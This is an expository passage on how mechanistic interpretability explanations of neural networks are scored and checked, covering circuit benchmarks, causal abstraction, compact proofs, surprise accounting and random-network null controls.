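Larger circuits usually score higher, so a convenient choice of size could give a method an advantage. Mueller and colleagues therefore use each method to produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and compute two averages over size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average of *f*, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average of |1 − *f*|, and 0 is best.

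If *f* is 1.2 over half the range of circuit sizes and 0.8 over the other half, the CPR is 1 and the CMD is 0.2. CPR suits finding components that help with a task, but CMD is better for explaining what the model does, because it penalises a circuit that outperforms the model by leaving out the negative name movers.

These are the CMD scores on the Mary and John task:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
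|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Exact ablation of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each connection, for all connections at once. The version with integrated gradients (EAP-IG-inputs) repeats the estimate at several points between the original and altered input, and did best overall. Information flow routes, which looks for similar activations without intervening, did worse than choosing connections at random on two of these models. The best CMD on the harder science questions, which the researchers used only with Llama, was 0.18, compared with 0.01 for Llama on the Mary and John task.

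Surprisingly, the exact calculation did poorly on Qwen. It was slow, so it was run on fewer examples. It also measures each connection on its own, and in a network with backup components, removing two components together can have a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

In the second part of the benchmark, methods have to find activations that represent a given variable. These are the interchange intervention accuracies for Llama-3.1 8B at the best layer:

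| Method | Position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question | Carry in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 91% | 65% |
| Selected single activations | 73% | 58% |
| Selected principal components | 74% | 56% |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 65% | 55% |
| All activations at that point | 68% | 45% |

Distributed alignment search generally performed best, unsurprisingly, since it uses the program's predictions to learn what to look for. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the raw activations. Mueller and colleagues call these activations neurons, but they include activations at points such as the residual stream. The result therefore doesn't settle the dispute over Goodfire's neurons, which are hidden units of feed-forward networks.

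The evidence for a carry was faint in Llama and at chance level in Gemma. These models may not carry the 1, just as Claude does not when it adds 36 and 59, or they may carry it in a form that these methods cannot find.

Later in 2025, entrants in a competition on the benchmark improved on the circuit results by combining several methods, and on the variable results partly by using nonlinear transformations.

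### Scores for attribution graphs

A circuit for a task has to work across many sentences, whereas an attribution graph traces the computation for a single prompt. Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced these graphs in 2025. They train a replacement for the model's feed-forward networks, built from sparse features that are easier to interpret. Because the replacement is imperfect, they add error nodes that make up the difference between its output and the original's on that prompt. The graph shows how strongly each word, feature and error node contributes to later features and to the output.

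Two scores measure how much of the graph depends on error nodes, which are the unexplained part. The replacement score is the share of the output's total input that traces back to the words of the prompt through features alone. The completeness score is the share of each node's direct input that comes from features or words, averaged over all nodes with more weight given to influential ones.

Suppose the output "Austin" gets 80% of its input from a feature for Texas and 20% from an error node. The Texas feature gets half of its input from the word "Dallas" and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. For the completeness score, the output has a weight of 1 and the feature has a weight of 0.8:

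(1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.8) = 0.67

The completeness score is higher because explaining the last step raises it even when the earlier step is partly unexplained. The score is unrelated to Wang and colleagues' criterion of the same name, because computing it doesn't involve removing anything from the network.

Both scores describe the graph, so a high score does not establish that the original model uses the same steps. Testing that requires intervening on the model itself, as Anthropic did when it swapped Texas for California. The original method also copies each head's attention pattern from the model without explaining it. This would be a serious gap for the Mary and John sentence. A graph could show that a head copied "Mary" to the output, but most of Wang and colleagues' circuit explains why that head attended to "Mary" instead of "John".

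### Matching any algorithm to any network

Distributed alignment search normally allows only rotations and similar linear transformations, but the definition of causal abstraction has no such limit. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that without this limit, almost any network matches almost any algorithm for the task the network performs.

The proof assumes that there are countably many inputs, that the network gives the right answers, and that no layer loses information about the input. It also assumes that at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output, and that the network is large enough for its layers to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

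Roughly, if every input produces different activations, the activations identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated transformation can extract any variable that depends on the input, even one the network never computes. When an experimenter swaps that variable, the transformation only has to turn the new combination of values back into an activation that leads to the output the proposed algorithm predicts, and such an activation exists by assumption. The transformation has to contain detailed information about the inputs and the rest of the network, which Sutter and colleagues call an extreme form of overfitting.

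They also showed that training can find such transformations in practice. On the Mary and John task, they tested an algorithm with one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second name in the sentence. With a nonlinear transformation, they reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on Pythia language models with random weights. These models were untrained, so they could not have learned the algorithm. The transformation had in effect learned to do the task itself and used the network only to produce the output.

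The largest of these models, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. The most complex transformation scored close to 100% throughout training, so its score could not be used to tell when the model learned the task. The accuracy of a linear transformation rose roughly in step with the model's. This suggests that linear transformations are more informative, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify this intuition.

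One reply is to require the transformation to work on new cases. Sutter and colleagues' transformations did well on new sentences with familiar names, but failed on sentences with names that were not in the training data. Splitting sentences at random into training and test sets would therefore not have exposed the problem.

Geiger and colleagues develop this reply. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some transformation can match to it, since the transformation does give control over the network's output. But they deny that every such match is a good explanation. We usually want to know what a system will do on new inputs or after further training, and a contrived match doesn't help us predict that. For example, a child who solves the equality task by comparing two pairs should still succeed when arrows replace the faces. If the variable "same"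 works only for faces, the child does not have the general concept.

Using only linear transformations, Huang and colleagues predicted wrong answers on unfamiliar inputs. This is good evidence that a match between a proposed circuit and the network can be more than overfitting.

The other reply is to restrict the transformation in advance. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, looks for each variable in a small linear subspace of the activations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a representation using only linear maps that never lengthen a vector.

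Allowing only linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly, which may be false. Researchers have found small recurrent networks that store a sequence nonlinearly, in layers like those of an onion. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model, but researchers who search only with linear methods are unlikely to find one. Sutter and colleagues recommend using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear storage, and otherwise reporting how accuracy changes with the map's complexity. Their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's accuracy on the task, so part of a score can come from the map itself even when the map is linear.

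## Choosing between explanations that fit equally well

Two explanations can pass the same intervention tests and still describe different mechanisms, as happened with small networks that learned to multiply in a group. A group is a set with an associative rule for combining any two members, in which one member changes nothing and every member has an inverse that undoes it. Much of the work uses the group of 120 ways to reorder five objects, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other. The network takes two reorderings as input and scores each of the 120 possible results.

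Every reordering has a matrix, and multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix of the combined reordering. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that the network multiplies the matrices of its two inputs and gives the highest score to the candidate whose matrix matches the product.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, concluded that the model works by elimination. A typical neuron is linked to a set such as "all reorderings that move object 2 to place 4". The neuron is inactive if the correct result is in that set. Otherwise, it raises the scores of all candidates outside the set. With a neuron for each of the 25 combinations of object and place, only the correct result has its score raised by every active neuron.

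Both teams had evidence from interventions. But in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the interventions for the elimination account on a network that the account could not fit, and the results went in the same direction as before.

Wu and colleagues found that both teams had described real properties of single neurons but not how the neurons work together. In the most common case, the matrices act on a four-dimensional space that contains five evenly spaced vectors, and every reordering shuffles these five. Each neuron belongs to one of 25 pairs of these vectors. Changing the input only reshuffles the pairs, so the total over all pairs depends only on how a candidate differs from the correct result. This explains why the neurons fit both the matrix account and the elimination account.

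They then tested the explanations by using them to guarantee a minimum accuracy:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each pair of inputs, find how far the correct result's score is above the next highest in the idealised network.
3. Work out the most by which the real network could reduce this lead.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than the possible reduction. The real network must be right on all of them.

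If the lead is 5 and the largest possible reduction is 3, the real network is certainly right. If the largest possible reduction is 6, it may still be right, but the explanation can't guarantee it. These are the results for 100 networks:

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 14,400 pairs of inputs | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Elimination account | 0% | – |
| Wu and colleagues' account | 50.4% | 0.75 s |

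The 50.4% average combines guarantees close to 100% for about half the networks with guarantees of 0% for most of the others. Inspection showed that 45 of the networks deviated from the new account, for example because some of the 25 pairs were missing. Among the other 55, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

The failed guarantees thus led Wu and colleagues to networks they had not understood. They acknowledge that the 0% for the elimination account is weaker evidence, because someone might find a better way to turn that account into a guarantee.

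### Explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this dispute to argue that researchers need general criteria for choosing between explanations. They collect such criteria, which they call explanatory virtues, from four traditions in the philosophy of science. For an explanation E, the main ones are:

| Virtue | Definition | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | P(data given E) | Fitting the data already seen |
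| Precision | Expected value of log P(data given E) if E is true | Narrow, risky predictions |
| Co-explanation | log [P(all data given E) / product of P(each observation given E)] | Connecting observations to each other |
| Simplicity | Number of parts, description length or shortest program | Low values |
| Fruitfulness | P(new data given E) | Predicting data that were not available when someone devised E |
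| Being hard to vary | E is at a local maximum of log accuracy − complexity | Having no small edit that improves the trade-off |

Suppose an explanation attributes a model's answers on two sentences to one shared mechanism, so the model will probably get both right or both wrong. Under this explanation, each answer has a 0.5 probability of being right, and the probability that both are right is 0.4. If the answers were independent, that probability would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Co-explanation is therefore log₂(0.4/0.25), or about 0.68 bits.

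The logarithm of accuracy, log₂ 0.4 = −1.32, already includes these 0.68 bits, because it is the sum of −2 bits for the separate observations and 0.68 bits for the connection between them. An evaluator who awards points for both accuracy and co-explanation therefore counts the connection twice. Co-explanation can also be high when the fit is poor. If an explanation gives each success a probability of 0.1 and both together 0.1, its co-explanation is 3.3 bits, although its accuracy is only 0.1, a quarter of the 0.4 above. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention conspiracy theories as a warning, because they connect many odd facts but need a lot of ad hoc detail to do it.

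Precision does not depend on what happened. An explanation that gives one of two outcomes a probability of 0.9 has a precision of −0.47 bits, compared with −1 bit for one that gives both outcomes 0.5. Its precision is still higher if the less likely outcome occurs.

The idea of being hard to vary comes from the physicist David Deutsch. A Greek myth attributes winter to the goddess Demeter's sadness while her daughter is with Hades. This explanation is easy to vary because a myth about a different goddess with a different sorrow would predict the same winters, whereas any change to the tilt in the axial-tilt explanation would change the seasons it predicts. The formula captures this difference only if the maximum has to be strict, meaning that every variant must score lower, because swapping Demeter for a goddess with an equally long name changes neither the fit nor the complexity.

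Ayonrinde and Jaburi also rate how well four kinds of method take the virtues into account:

| Method | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering inputs or activations | Testable, and the number of clusters controls simplicity | Gives no causal mechanism, and outliers may spoil its predictions |
| Sparse autoencoders | Fit, predictions on new data, and one dictionary for all activations in a layer | Researchers can add features without clear justification, and some features hardly affect the output |
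| Circuits | Testable, causal and faithful under interventions | Little connection between circuits for different tasks, and few general laws |
| Compact proofs | Measure accuracy and simplicity directly, and usually need a causal account | Nobody knows how to get useful results for large models |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi based these ratings on their own judgement, guided by a written rubric, and they rated methods, not particular explanations. They also had a stake in the outcome, because Jaburi is one of Wu's co-authors and Ayonrinde helped develop a version of sparse autoencoders that the two discuss favourably.

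### Three measures of simplicity

Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard simplicity as one of the most important virtues, but say that interpretability researchers have yet to settle how to measure it. The three measures in the table can disagree widely. Consider the complete table of answers for the group of 120 reorderings:

- Its number of parts is either 1 or 14,400, depending on whether the whole table or each entry counts as a part.
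- Its description length as a plain list is about 99,000 bits, because each of the 14,400 entries takes log₂ 120 ≈ 6.9 bits.
- The shortest program that produces it is far shorter, since a few lines of code can carry out one reordering after another.

An explanation's simplicity is easier to measure by its description length than by the length of the shortest program that produces it, because an evaluator can choose a code and count the bits. No general procedure can find the shortest program, and its length depends on the programming language.

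The choice matters for sparse autoencoders. Researchers usually prefer dictionaries that need few active features per token, which is a count of parts. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose using description length instead. They imagine sending a network's activations to a friend by listing which features are active and how strongly:

bits per token ≈ active features × (bits for each strength + log₂ of dictionary size)

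They compare a public sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 with two extremes. One sends the activations unchanged. The other uses a dictionary with an entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so a single entry is always enough. At 7 bits per strength, the formula gives:

| Method | Numbers sent per token | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged activations | 768 | – | 768 × 7 = 5,376 |
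| Sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 65 × (7 + 14.6) = 1,405 |
| One entry for every text | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 7 + 1,999 = 2,006 |

For the last row, Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits, which is 7 × 1,999, but their formula adds these two numbers, which gives 2,006. The sparse autoencoder still needs the fewest bits, though by a much smaller margin. If we counted active features instead, the dictionary of all texts would rank best, even though it only memorises its inputs.

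The comparison favours the sparse autoencoder in one respect, since it captures only 93% of the variance while the other two methods lose nothing. The comparison also leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary. At 7 bits per number, the sparse autoencoder's dictionary takes about 134 million bits. Compared with sending unchanged activations, the sparse autoencoder saves that many bits after roughly 34,000 tokens. The dictionary of all texts would never save as many bits as it takes to send.

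Description length also helps to decide when one feature should become several. Suppose that 10% of texts are in French and 10% are about cooking. A dictionary can have one feature for each property, or it can have three features that never occur together: French only, cooking only, and French cooking. Both reconstruct the activations equally well. If the sender codes each feature separately, and we count only the bits that indicate whether it is active, the results are:

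| Texts with both properties | Active features on average, two-feature dictionary | Same, three-feature dictionary | Bits, two-feature dictionary | Bits, three-feature dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The three-feature dictionary always has fewer active features, so a researcher who minimises that number will keep splitting features. A researcher who minimises description length would split features in the second case, where most French texts are about cooking, but not in the first, where the two properties are unrelated.

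Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on images of handwritten digits and compared those with the same reconstruction error. The autoencoder with the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes. Autoencoders with more active features had features that looked like small fragments of digits, and those with fewer had features that looked like nearly complete digits. Strokes seem the most natural parts of a digit, but this is a judgement from looking at the features. The experiment did not test whether any network uses strokes to recognise digits.

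### Compact proofs

Wu and colleagues took their test from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross describes interpretability as compressing explanations of large models, and proofs as a way to measure how much compression a researcher has achieved. The method has four steps:

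1. Use the explanation to simplify the network's computation, for instance by treating many inputs as one case.
2. For everything that the explanation leaves out, assume the values that would do the most harm.
3. Calculate from the real weights the share of inputs on which the network must still be right. This is a lower bound on its accuracy.
4. Score how tight the bound is, by dividing it by the true accuracy, and how cheap the proof is, by counting the arithmetic operations it needs.

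The second step resembles the ablations used to test circuits, but it substitutes the worst possible value instead of zero or an average. The bound is valid even if the explanation is wrong, because a false explanation can only loosen the bound or make the proof need more computation.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model has one layer with a single attention head and no feed-forward network. The explanation is that the head attends far more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4.

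The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million possible sequences. A proof that needs less compute checks only sequences with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. For 10, 50, 20, 30, for example, it checks sequences made from 50, 30 and 10 and from 50, 30 and 20. Gross and colleagues prove that if a network of this kind is right on all these simpler sequences, it is also right on the original. Other proofs need even less compute because they also use the fact that the head gives little attention to small numbers, so many small numbers can be treated as one case.

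| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Check sequences with up to three distinct numbers | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Also group small numbers together | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 34.9% | 2²¹ |

The second proof needs about 4 million times fewer operations than the first, and its bound is less than 5 percentage points lower. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs generally relied on more understanding of the network and gave looser bounds.

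The last two rows use the same explanation, but one guarantee is twice as high as the other because the proofs bound a sum differently. Suppose a sum has two parts, worth 0 and 10 in one situation and 10 and 0 in another. The total is always 10, but adding the lowest value of each part gives a lower bound of 0. The better proof bounds such connected parts together. A poor bound can therefore result from the proof method rather than the explanation.

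Gross and colleagues also compared networks using proofs of the same type. One proof replaces the head's attention scores with their main pattern, in which attention depends only on the size of the number. The bound was generally tighter for networks where this pattern was more dominant. This is evidence that a tight bound reflects a faithful explanation, though the pattern's dominance accounted for only about 41% of the variation in tightness in the clearest case.

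The main obstacle to proving guarantees for larger models is that worst-case bounds on small errors add up. Suppose a computation adds up 100 errors that can each be +1 or −1. If their signs are random, the total will typically be about 10 in size, but the proven bound has to be 100 unless we can prove that the errors partly cancel. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the worst-case error became orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the guarantee was useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

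Another obstacle is that people have had to write a proof for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how software could in principle derive one from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. The proof treats each feature as if it acted alone, so its error depends on how much the features interact. To reduce this interaction, the researchers trained crosscoders on a small story-writing model with a penalty for letting several features influence the same neuron.

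Keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in the model's middle layer preserved 63% of the performance that the penalised crosscoder recovered with all its features, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. The resulting bounds are informative for a single feed-forward layer but not yet for the whole model, so as of 2026 compact proofs remain a test for small networks.

### Surprise accounting

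The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' work, does not expect proofs to scale to large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof has to allow for every possible interaction between a network's parts, including accidental ones. ARC wants to replace proofs with heuristic explanations, which assume that parts are unrelated until someone points out a relation. Similarly, we can estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros by treating the digits as random.

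For the networks that find the largest of four numbers, a heuristic explanation gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' bounds were. However, such an estimate can be badly wrong if nobody has noticed an important relation, such as a hidden backdoor.

ARC scores these explanations by adding up two kinds of surprise, both in bits:

total surprise = surprise in the explanation + surprise left in the outcome

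The first term counts the facts the explanation has to specify, and the second measures how unlikely the outcome remains once we know them. These terms correspond to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound, but unlike those quantities, they have the same unit, so we can add them.

ARC's example is a seemingly random circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of its eight inputs. Without an explanation, each TRUE has a probability of one half, so the 256 outputs carry 256 bits of surprise. Stating that the last gate is an OR takes 1 bit. A random OR gate outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so this lowers the remaining surprise to 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106 bits.

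| What the explanation points out | Surprise in the explanation | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also how the NOT gates in the two halves match | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also how the AND and OR gates match | 23 | 0 | 23 |

On its own, the pattern of NOT gates saves barely more than the 15 bits needed to describe it. Together with the pattern of AND and OR gates, it shows that one half of the circuit always outputs the opposite of the other. The last gate therefore computes "A or not A", which is always true.

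A list of all 256 outputs would also leave no surprise, but it would take 256 bits and so be no better than no explanation. "The output is always TRUE" is much shorter than either, but it only restates what we want to explain. Surprise accounting requires the explanation to derive the outputs from the circuit's gates, which makes it different from choosing the shortest description of the data.

ARC has not yet turned this into a practical test for large networks. Counting the bits is easy when a gate is either an AND or an OR, but a neural network's weights can take many values, and the number of bits an explanation takes depends on which patterns we consider possible in advance. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* describes a later goal of the programme, to predict properties of a network's outputs at least as accurately as we could by running it on a sample of inputs.

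### Explanatory power without a charge for length

Philosophers have also tried to measure how much an explanation reduces surprise. Schupbach and Sprenger (2011), in *The Logic of Explanatory Power*, list seven conditions that such a measure should meet and prove that only one formula meets them all. For a hypothesis *h* and an outcome *e*, it is

power = [P(*h* given *e*) − P(*h* given not *e*)] / [P(*h* given *e*) + P(*h* given not *e*)]

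It ranges from −1, if *h* rules out *e*, to 1, if *h* guarantees *e*. It is 0 if *h* makes no difference to the probability of *e*. By Bayes' theorem, we can also write it as (*r* − 1)/(*r* + 1), where *r* is the odds of *e* given *h* divided by the odds of *e* before we consider *h*. If an explanation raises the probability of "Mary" from 0.5 to 0.9, then *r* is 9 and the power is 0.8.

This measure doesn't penalize length. In ARC's example, the complete explanation has a power of exactly 1, and so does the list of 256 outputs. Even "the last gate is an OR" has a power less than 10⁻⁴⁴ below 1, because it makes an extremely improbable outcome far more likely. Adding an irrelevant statement to an explanation also leaves its power unchanged, as one of the seven conditions requires, whereas surprise accounting would penalize the extra statement.

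Schupbach and Sprenger apply their measure only to hypotheses that already count as explanations, so they could exclude the list of outputs on other grounds. But an evaluator choosing between a short explanation and a long one needs to add a separate measure of simplicity.

The two approaches also differ when someone adds an irrelevant fact to the outcome. Suppose a theory raises the probability of an observation from 0.1 to 0.8. If we add an unrelated coin landing heads, the theory raises the joint probability from 0.05 to 0.4. Both probabilities become eight times higher, so the theory removes 3 bits of surprise in each case. But Schupbach and Sprenger's formula gives the theory less explanatory power when the coin is included, 0.85 instead of 0.95. They consider this an advantage over an older measure that uses only the ratio of the probabilities. By that measure, Einstein's theory of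 the random motion of particles explains this motion and the mating season of tree frogs together as well as it explains the motion alone.

Surprise accounting uses the same ratio, so the reduction in surprise does not show that the theory fails to explain the coin. This failure shows up in the remaining surprise, which rises by 1 bit.

### Whether simpler explanations are likelier to be true

When two explanations fit equally well, preferring the simpler one makes sense if it is more likely to be true. A common way to express this preference is to halve an explanation's prior probability for every extra bit of length, so an explanation that is 10 bits shorter than its rival starts out 1,024 times as probable. This is a strong assumption about what training produces. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite philosophical work to support the view that the virtues they look for in explanations are signs of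 truth, but they do not test this view on neural networks.

The group networks provide some evidence that training favours mechanisms that need fewer neurons. Chughtai and colleagues had found that the networks learned one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another, which was puzzling because the two are the same size. On Wu and colleagues' account, the common kind needs at least 25 neurons and the rare kind at least 100. Across all the kinds of matrix, networks more often learned those that needed fewer vectors, and so fewer neurons.

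However, such mechanisms are not always easy to describe. The elimination account is probably easier to state than Wu and colleagues', but it leaves out how the neurons combine. Claude adds two numbers along parallel paths, which takes longer to explain than carrying the 1. A simpler account of how GPT-2 small does the Mary and John task would omit its backup heads.

Training also does not reliably find the neatest mechanism, even for a simple task. Almost half of Wu and colleagues' networks deviated from the neat explanation. In some of these, one vector varied when it should have been constant. Those networks had larger weights and made worse predictions, which suggests that training had got stuck at an inferior solution. Chughtai and colleagues likewise found that all their networks used mechanisms from the same family, but which ones each network learned was arbitrary.

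Shortening an explanation can also make it less accurate. Gross and colleagues' shortest proofs left out small but nonzero parts of the computation, so they described the network less faithfully.

To test directly whether shorter explanations are right more often, researchers would need many trained networks whose mechanisms had been established independently, and pairs of explanations that fit each network equally well but differ in length. None of these studies did this. Until someone does, simplicity is a good reason to test one explanation before another, but an experiment for which the two predict different results is better evidence of which is true.

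## Checking that the score itself means something

Methods can also produce convincing explanations where there is nothing to explain. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The usual analysis at the time found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and the analysis tested each one separately, so a few gave positive results by chance.

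In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability research has the same problem, because many of its methods find plausible explanations in networks with random weights. An untrained network has learned nothing, so if a method scores as well on it as on the trained network, the score is not evidence about what the trained network learned. The untrained network serves as a null control, showing what score a method can get by chance.

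### Comparing a score with random networks

Méloux and colleagues tested probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. They used BERT, an older language model, and trained a probe at each layer to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Every layer did much better than guessing. They then trained the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights and computed

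p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

If 30 of the 100 random networks match the real one, p is 31/101, or about 0.31. If none do, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty random networks are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05 if none of them match, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

For film reviews, no layer of BERT was significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers were. The other layers may still contain the information, since a word's identity reveals a lot about its part of speech, and much of this information survives a pass through random layers. The difference between the trained and random networks' scores measures what training added. Comparing the trained network with guessing overstates it.

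The choice of random network determines what the comparison tests. In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's activations. They kept the trained embeddings, the numbers that represent each token at the start, and randomised only the later layers. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and this share fell to 38% after the random layers. By the end of the network, the trained layers did significantly better than the random ones. Randomising the embeddings too would have tested the effect of training the whole model, not just the later layers.

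### Attribution maps that ignore the model

Years earlier, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues had used random weights to test methods that highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's answer (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018). They randomised the classifier's layers one after another, starting from the output, and compared each new saliency map with the original.

| Method | How it scores pixels | Effect of random weights |
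|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast the class's score changes with each pixel | Map changes |
| GradCAM | The same, for the last convolutional layer | Map changes |
| Guided Backprop | Gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back | Almost no change |
| Gradient times input | Gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | Looks similar, but the signs change |

Looking at the maps is not enough to judge an explanation. Gradient times input multiplies the gradients by the image, so the outline of a bird remains visible even when the gradients come from random weights. An edge detector, which uses no model, also produced maps that looked much like some of the explanations.

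Adebayo and colleagues also trained classifiers on shuffled labels, so the networks had to memorise them. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the digit's shape was no longer related to its label.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the choice of pictures could have caused this result. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a correct map highlights it, and a random network's map may do so too. Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which the correct map differs from what a random network's map would highlight. In one task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted both halves for the random network but only the espresso for the trained one.

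This is good evidence that Guided Backprop can respond to what a model has learned. It doesn't make the method's maps of ordinary digits more informative, because those maps look nearly the same whether or not the model has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that passing such a check is too weak a requirement for choosing between methods.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

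In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same check to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made versions of each with random weights, keeping the trained embeddings in some versions. They trained autoencoders on 100 million tokens and sampled 100 features from each. They then used Llama 3.1 70B to describe the features and to predict whether marked words in new texts would activate them.

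They also kept the trained weights but replaced the embeddings with fresh random noise every time a token occurred, which removed any stable link between the words and the activations. In the largest model, the results were:

| Weights | Real text | Noise in place of the embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | High scores | Close to guessing |
| Random | Similarly high scores | Not tested |

The scores therefore depended much more on the text than on what the model had learned. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models.

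One reply is that the features of a random network are real, because text itself has structure. Suppose an activation *x* is a sum of a few features, *x* = *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are the feature directions and most entries of *z* are zero. A random layer that multiplies *x* by a matrix *W* gives (*WD*)*z*, which has the same few active features in new directions. Real layers are nonlinear, but in toy experiments random nonlinear layers also preserved this structure, and sometimes seemed to strengthen it.

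A random network differs from a dead salmon because it does process its input. If an autoencoder finds a feature for the word "trainers" in it, that feature may be real, but it would be wrong to attribute it to training.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models that doesn't show up in the average scores. They used entropy to measure how many different tokens activate a feature. Entropy is 0 bits if only one token activates the feature and 3 bits if the activation is divided evenly among eight. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In random models it stayed low, and features that responded to many tokens tended to have poor descriptions. Only trained models had features that responded to many tokens and still had accurate descriptions. A fairer comparison would therefore match features by how many tokens activate them.

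Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and made parts of the autoencoder random instead. Their restricted autoencoders scored nearly as well as ordinary ones:

| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | Restricted autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
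| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

However, the restriction was often loose. In the version that did best overall, each feature's direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. It could therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with almost any other direction, because √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, so these features could still learn a lot. When the directions were completely fixed, the score for changing facts and the variance explained both fell to about 0.6.

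Their experiment on artificial data is more convincing because they built the activations from 3,200 known features, some of them very rare, and could check which ones were recovered. All four kinds of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore get a good reconstruction score and still miss most of the features.

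### Searching through many candidates

The salmon study also shows that running many tests can produce false positives. Suppose a researcher checks 1,000 features for a link with lying, using a test that wrongly passes 1% of unrelated features. If none of the features is linked to lying, about 10 will still pass. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. If 20 of the features are linked to lying and the test finds all of them, about 30 will pass, and about a third of those will be false positives.

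The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false find below 1%, each feature would need a p-value below 0.00001. Reaching that with the formula for random networks would take 99,999 random networks. Testing the finds again on new data takes much less computation, and only about 1 in 100 of the false ones should pass. Researchers can also repeat the whole search on each random network and compare its best feature with the best feature in the trained network.

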